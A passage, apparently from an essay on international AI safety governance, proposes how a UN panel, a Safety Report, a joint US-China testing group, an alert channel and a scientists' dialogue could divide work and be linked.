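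A reasonable division would be:

- The UN panel explains the evidence to all governments.
- The Safety Report assesses disputed research on the most capable models.
- A technical group writes and runs joint tests.
- The official channel carries alerts between Washington and Beijing.
- A private dialogue lets scientists find out why the other side objects to something.

These bodies would need some formal links. Pouget and colleagues suggest written agreements on how one body will use another's findings, along with observer seats and shared staff. They also warn against tying the bodies together too closely, because a political quarrel in one could then delay the others. The two existing reports already share a leader, Bengio, so a successful attack on his neutrality would damage both.

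The technical group is the only part of this division that does not yet exist in a form that includes both the United States and China. The two countries could begin by testing one American and one Chinese model that anyone can download, which would avoid the problem of access. Their institutes would publish the rules first, run the same test separately and then compare every trial. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices would be a natural place to arrange the joint test.
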